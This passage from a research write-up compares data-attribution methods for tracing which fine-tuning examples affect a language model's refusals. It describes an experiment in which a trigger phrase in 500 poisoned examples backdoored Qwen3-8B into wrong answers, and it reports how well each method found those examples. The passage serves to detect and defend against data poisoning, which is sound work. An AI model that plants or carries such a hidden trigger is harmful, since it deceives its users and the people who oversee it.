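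- **Layers.** The 2024 study and DATE-LM compared hidden states in the final layer. LARF and DataShield chose layers nearer the middle, where their developers found a stronger connection with refusal.
- **Model.** LESS was slightly better than representation similarity on Pythia-1B and far worse on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same data.
- **Type of test.** Representation similarity won at recovering planted examples from Llama-3.1-8B's training data, and LESS won after retraining.

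The choice of tokens was decisive in a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Another 500 contained the same phrase in a different context, with correct answers. These harmless examples resemble the harmful ones, as refusal demonstrations do in a safety dataset.

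Representation similarity had an average AUPRC of 0.492, with a standard deviation of 0.283 over three seeds, and flagged 21.2% of the look-alikes, about twice as many as a random ranking would. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.481 when it measured the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when it measured only the raw score of the answer letter. The second version flagged 0.1% of the look-alikes. Removing the top tenth of its ranking and retraining lowered the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% achieved by removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples.

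A method that takes more compute can therefore be much better than hidden-state similarity when it measures the right behaviour. For refusal, the closest equivalent to the answer letter would be the margin between refusal and compliance words at the start of an answer. But the advantage depended on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, which learned the trigger less well, representation similarity scored 0.626 and TracIn 0.464.

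In a related test, the researchers added the error signals of the training example and the test answer to the hidden-state comparison, which normally leaves them out. This raised the AUPRC for finding training examples with wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984, though with hidden states from the last layer it was only 0.320. The missing error signals therefore mattered far more than any weakness in the hidden states themselves, and recovering them doesn't require the full gradient of the weights.

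### What the scores cost

DATE-LM's compute estimates come from a different task, choosing good fine-tuning data. Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 and trained on them. The total compute was 6 times that of random selection when they used hidden states and 11 times when they used gradients.

Most of that comes from scoring 20 times as many examples as the model then trains on. If a forward pass over one example takes one unit of compute, a backward pass with LoRA takes about one more. Two passes of training on 10,000 examples then take 40,000 units, while scoring 200,000 examples takes 200,000 units with hidden states and 400,000 with gradients. Scoring and training together therefore take 6 times as much compute as training alone with hidden states, and 11 times as much with gradients. For a developer who scores only the 10,000 examples intended for training, those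 totals would be 1.25 and 1.5 times.

Selection took about four hours with hidden states and nine with gradients on one GPU. In the harmful-data test, LESS took nine GPU-hours for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 24 to fine-tune it. Correcting for curvature takes much more compute. EKFAC took 12 GPU-hours for Llama-3.2-1B, three times as long as fine-tuning it. *Concept Influence* reports a larger gap in running time between hidden states and influence functions. For 1,000 examples, a simple projection took 57 seconds and influence functions took 1,161. Generating the model's own responses for comparison raised the projection's time to 142 seconds.

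The table gives rough costs for valuing 10,000 examples. The first two rows come from the arithmetic above, and the last three use the earlier assumptions for each method.

| Method | Compute, in fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.25 |
| Gradient score | 0.5 |
| EKFAC | 3 |
| MAGIC, for one utility | 3 to 5 |
| Regression datamodel | 60,000, each on half the data |
| Shapley values from 100 orders | 1,000,000, on half the data on average |

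The difference in compute between hidden-state and gradient scores is small enough that a developer could calculate both. If using a gradient score lowered ASR by even a few more points, that would easily justify the extra compute, which is a quarter of a fine-tuning run. Only the methods that retrain the model take too much compute for a dataset of this size.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published Shapley values or datamodels of refusal for single examples, so gradient and hidden-state scores can't yet be compared with them. Li and colleagues (2024) call Shapley values and leave-one-out impractical for language models, and Schoenegger and Roth excluded retraining methods as intractable. Jiao and colleagues point out that even an LDS takes hundreds of training runs. These objections are sound for full datasets but much weaker for the pool of 200 examples suggested earlier,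 where a run might take two minutes.

Such a study would first need to define an example's true value. *GradShield* (2026) defines an example's harm as the average rise in a safety score, over data orders and other random choices, when the example is left out. This is the average leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. Banzhaf values would be a better target for a first study because they need far fewer runs.

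The pool should contain ordinary answers, refusal demonstrations and some known harmful examples, so that an example's similarity can differ from its effect on the model. Each run would fine-tune the same chat model on a random half of the pool with a new seed. The researchers would record the log-probability margin between refusing and complying, a judged attack success rate (ASR), and over-refusal.

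The 1,400 runs mentioned earlier would be enough for a rough datamodel but not for judging individual values. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.25 points and the refusal rate varies by five points between seeds. Each Banzhaf value estimated from 1,400 runs would then have a standard error of about 0.27 points, and even a score that matched the true values perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.68 with the estimates. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.1 points and the highest possible correlation rises to about 0.93.

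Noise from seeds also limits the LDS. Under the same assumptions, the sums of true values for random halves of the pool would vary by only about 1.8 points, far less than that noise. With one run per test subset, even perfect values would have a correlation of only about 0.33 with the measured refusal rates. Averaging 25 seeds per subset would raise this to about 0.87, but 100 test subsets would then take 2,500 runs. With the 10,000 runs for the Banzhaf values, the total would be about 420 GPU-hours. Using the log-probability margin might take fewer runs if it varies less between seeds relative to the effects of the examples.

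The gradient and hidden-state scores should use the same harmful and safe anchors and the same response tokens, with several layers tested for each. Otherwise, a difference between the scores could come from any of those choices. The comparison should also include WildGuard and response length, because they need no access to the model's internals. The researchers would then remove the 10, 20 and 40 examples that each method ranks most harmful, retrain with at least a dozen new seeds, and compare the results with random removals of the same size.
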